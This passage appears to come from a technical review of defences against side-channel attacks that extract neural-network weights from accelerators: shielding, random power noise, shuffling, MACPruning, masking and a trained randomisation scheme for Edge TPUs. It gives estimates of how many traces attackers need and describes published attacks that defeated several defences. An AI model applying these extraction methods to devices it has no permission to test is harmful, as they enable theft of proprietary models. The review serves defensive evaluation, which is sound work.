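| Shuffling | Moves each leak to a random moment | Time, and a chip that can change the order of its work |
| Masking | Splits each value into random shares, so that no single share reveals it | Time and chip area |

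### Shielding keeps out only those who stay outside

Mohammadi and colleagues describe metal enclosures, absorbing materials and power filters as expensive defences that hardly slow the chip, but they give no measurements of how much these defences reduce the signal.

If a shield cuts the field outside the case to a tenth and the receiver's noise stays the same, the SNR falls by a factor of 100. At low SNR, an attacker then needs about 100 times as many traces. In the far field, the attacker could make up the loss by moving ten times closer, so ModelSpy's range would shrink from six metres to about 60 centimetres. That would stop most passers-by, but the owner of a camera can get around the shield by opening the case.

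Cables also carry the signal through the shield. Treff, for example, measured the current that Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 drew through its USB cable. A filter can smooth that current but does not help against a sensor on the die or a probe held between the filter and the chip.

### Random noise averages out

*ARMOR-IMC* protects a compute-in-memory chip by switching on an additional load that draws a new random amount of power, between 0.2 and 0.4 watts, in each run. The power difference between classes of digit is smaller, at about 0.14 watts. All the results come from a circuit simulator, and the researchers did not run a correlation attack.

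The load's average of 0.3 watts hides nothing, because it is the same for every input. Only the variation helps. For a uniform distribution, the standard deviation is the width of the range divided by √12, which gives 0.2/√12 = 0.058 watts. Averaging repeated runs of the same input reduces it:

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the added noise | A 140-milliwatt difference, in standard deviations |
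|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 mW | 2.4 |
| 10 | 18 mW | 7.7 |
| 100 | 5.8 mW | 24 |

The defence depends on whether the attacker can repeat the input and average the measurements. Someone stealing weights from their own camera may be able to, but someone spying on another person's camera gets each frame only once. The researchers rejected a fixed correction for each input partly because averaging could defeat it, but they did not test averaging against their random noise.

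Even a single run can reveal whether the input is a 0 or a 1. In the paper's example, the protected chip draws 4.79 to 4.97 watts for a 0 and 4.93 to 5.12 watts for a 1, and the ranges overlap by only about 34 milliwatts. If the values are spread evenly, about four runs in five fall outside the overlap and identify the digit. Other digits are harder to tell apart. Without the added noise, the average power for the ten digits differs by at most 74 milliwatts, and images of the same digit vary by about as much, which averaging cannot remove.

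The added noise does little to protect a single weight. In the simulation, power varies from input to input with a standard deviation of about 59 milliwatts, and nearly all of that variation comes from other weights, which is already noise to the attacker. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 58 milliwatts roughly doubles the noise variance and therefore the number of traces the attacker needs. Increasing the number of traces 100-fold would require noise with a standard deviation of about 590 milliwatts, and the load producing it would have to draw at least 1 watt on average. A 10,000-fold increase would require a load drawing about 10 watts, roughly twice the 4.7 watts the chip uses.

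An attacker may not need to average, because a load that stays constant during a run raises the whole trace by the same amount, and comparing two moments in the trace cancels it out. *ARMOR-IMC* mentions switching the load at random intervals, which could make this harder, but gives no results for it.

### Shuffling fails if the order leaks

Shuffling makes the chip do its multiplications in a new random order each run. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the leak from each multiplication can then appear at any of 784 moments. An attacker who analyzes only one of those moments needs about 615,000 times as many traces as without shuffling, and one who adds up the signal from all of them needs 784 times as many.

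Shuffling gives no protection if the attacker can read the order from the power trace. Software usually shuffles with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which swaps the last item in a list with a randomly chosen one, then does the same for the items before it. To choose an item, the processor divides a random number by the number of items left and keeps the remainder. *BlackJack* (2023) identifies a leak in this calculation. An attacker who reads the leak from the trace can undo each swap and put the pieces of the trace back in order.

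*BlackJack* avoids the problem by shuffling in hardware. *Make Shuffling Great Again* keeps the shuffle in software, but hides the random number with a secret factor and replaces the vulnerable division. This software method takes 4% more time than an ordinary shuffle for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% more for a layer of 1,000.

Shuffling also needs sequential operations. Brosch and colleagues recommend it for small accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations at once. On those, it also helps against a local probe, because the multiplications of a single processing element no longer line up from trace to trace. For general processors, *ShuffleV* (2025) proposes a core that shuffles the instructions of any program and inserts dummy ones, without changes to the software.

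A shuffled network can pass the usual leakage test, which compares only average measurements, and still leak. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, measured a microcontroller that shuffled the 784 multiplications of one neuron and also protected the shuffled order. In one comparison with 25,000 traces per group, the usual test stayed below its threshold of 4.5 throughout. The Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions, crossed its threshold at three of 108,300 samples.

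Three crossings are weak evidence on their own, since chance would produce about 0.7. But the new test also persistently crossed its threshold in all four of the team's comparisons once each group had about 20,000 traces. One of its two strongest points was near the end of the recording, when the neuron's sum is complete and no longer depends on the order, so shuffling cannot hide it.

Using those two points and 50,000 traces, Mikulec and colleagues recovered only the weight's exponent, which gives its size to within a factor of two. They assumed the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5, which left only 14 possible exponents, so they may have found the right one by chance.

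### One set of traces, two results

Another defence, MACPruning, always processes the pixels that matter most to the network's accuracy and skips the multiplications for each of the others with a set probability. Skipping them shifts the later operations in time and changes which products are in the partial sum, so the attacker's predictions are often wrong.

In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) built their own version of the defence on a microcontroller because its designers had not released theirs. Important, processed and skipped pixels each left a pattern of a different length and shape in the trace. Their software used these patterns to cut out the pieces for important pixels and join them into new, aligned traces. It also identified which pixels the chip had skipped and corrected the predicted sums accordingly.

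| Attack, with 50,000 traces | Important weights recovered, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Standard attack, defence off | 24 |
| Standard attack, defence on | 3 |
| Adapted attack, defence on | 24 |

The last two rows use the same recordings. In all three cases, the researchers supplied the true values of earlier weights. The adapted attack also recovered all ten of the less important weights they targeted, because the processor still leaked each one while handling the important weight that followed. Casalino and colleagues argue that rewriting the program without visible branches would not fix the defence, since processing a pixel would still look different from skipping it.

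### Masking removes the average, not the spread

Masking changes the numbers the chip computes with. Suppose a pixel has the value 200 and the chip draws the random number 77. The chip then splits the pixel into two shares, 123 and 77. For a weight of 3, it calculates 3 × 123 and 3 × 77 separately, and the results add up to 600, the same as 3 × 200. The random number changes every run, so neither share alone should reveal the pixel. Activation functions are harder to mask, because the chip has to find the sign of a sum without adding the shares together.

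A first-order attack, which compares only averages, should then find nothing. An example with one secret bit shows what remains. The two shares are equal if the secret is 0 and different if it is 1:

| Secret bit | Possible shares | Total number of 1s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | Always 1 | 1 |

The total has the same average whatever the secret is, but it varies only when the secret is 0. A second-order attack detects this by squaring each measurement's distance from the average, because these squares are larger on average when the secret is 0.

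*MaskedNet* (2019) tested first-order and second-order attacks on an FPGA by measuring its supply current. With the random numbers switched off, an attack succeeded with 200 traces. With them on, the first-order attack failed with 100,000 traces, but a second-order attack succeeded with about 3,700. The design left the sign of each share unmasked and hid it with balanced circuits, which are meant to use the same power for either value. The two signs were distinguishable in a test after 40,000 traces.

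The board had little noise, which helped the attacks. Noise protects a masked design more than an unprotected one, because a second-order attack squares the noise along with the signal. At low SNR, if the noise variance is ten times higher, a first-order attack needs about ten times as many traces and a second-order attack about 100 times as many.

Masking makes an accelerator slower and larger. In *MaskedNet*, it increased the clock cycles per run from 3,192 to 7,248 and used 2.7 times as many of the FPGA's look-up tables. According to *Make Shuffling Great Again*, extending masking to an entire network made it 3.5 times slower and 5.9 times larger.

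*BoMaNet* (2020), the first fully masked neural network accelerator, reports no leakage in a first-order test with up to 2 million traces. In the one-bit example above, a first-order test would detect no leakage however many traces it used, even though an attacker could still read the secret.

Even the first-order guarantee depends on the shares leaking independently. ModuloNET, a later masked design, had passed first-order tests with up to 1 million traces, according to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024). In *Bake It Till You Make It*, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it on an FPGA, fixed a flaw and confirmed that it had no first-order leakage at normal temperature. They then heated the chip by repeatedly writing alternating 1s and 0s into the memory that stores the network's inputs. The leakage test crossed its threshold at some points, and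 they extracted secret weights with a first-order attack. The heating required control over the inputs but no change to the circuit.

### A defence for Edge TPUs already in use

Most of these defences need new circuits or control over the order of operations. Google's Edge TPU offers neither, since it runs a fixed set of operations and cannot follow if/else instructions. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) therefore build the protection in during training. They train several versions of each layer so that the network works with any combination of them, and they penalise similarity between versions. The device then picks a random combination for each run.

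The chip selects a version without an if/else instruction by multiplying the chosen version by 1 and the others by 0, then adding the results. For convolutional layers, it has to run every version in random order and keep one output. The protected networks ran 2.6 to 5.6 times slower. EfficientNet took 62 milliseconds instead of 19.5, even with only two layers protected. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

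The team removed the board's fan, scanned the chip's package for the strongest signal and left the probe there. They recorded 1.25 billion samples per second, or 2.5 per clock cycle, and compared traces from fixed and random inputs. Since t grows with the square root of the number of traces, the fall in t shows how many more traces would produce the original value:

| Layer | Total traces | Peak t, unprotected | Peak t, protected | Increase in traces for the same t |
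|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, first layer | 100,000 | 155 | 152 | 1.04 times |
| Digit classifier, second layer | 100,000 | 312 | 101 | 9.5 times |
| EfficientNet, first layer | 20,000 | 511 | 146 | 12 times |
| EfficientNet, second layer | 20,000 | 285 | 146 | 3.8 times |

All the protected values are still far above the threshold of 4.5. The team came closer to it with eight versions of the digit classifier trained to be very different from each other. With 20,000 traces, most of the second layer's values fell below the threshold, but its peak was slightly above and the first layer reached 42. A value of 4 with 20,000 traces should reach about 9 with 100,000.

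Kurian and colleagues did not try to recover weights, so the defence's protection against weight theft is unknown. The test varied the inputs, which this defence does not protect, and some of the remaining leakage concerns them. But an attacker needs only one version of each layer, because any combination of versions works. With two versions, predictions for one would fit half of the traces, so the correlation would halve and the attack would need about four times as many traces as without the defence. If the traces also showed which version the chip had picked, the attacker could sort them and would need only about twice as many.

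### What a fair test would state

A result of "no leakage in N traces" can come from a poor measurement as easily as from a good defence. In *BarraCUDA*, one probe detected no GPU signal on the surface of the Jetson Orin Nano, but another probe picked one up. A leakage test using the first probe in that position could have passed an unprotected chip.

A fair test should report how many traces the same setup needs with the defence switched off, as *MaskedNet* does. It should also describe the probe, the search for its best position, the sampling rate and the temperature. The number of traces should match what an attacker could collect. *BarraCUDA* used up to 20 million, ten times as many as *BoMaNet*'s test. A leak with a t-value of 2 in 2 million traces would reach about 6 in 20 million.

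The analysis should include attacks designed by someone who knows the defence. Casalino and colleagues published their code and traces, so others can try better attacks on the same recordings. The main result would then be the smallest number of traces with which any attack succeeded. For *MaskedNet*, that number is about 3,700, which is 18 times as many as without masking, although the first-order attack failed even with 100,000.
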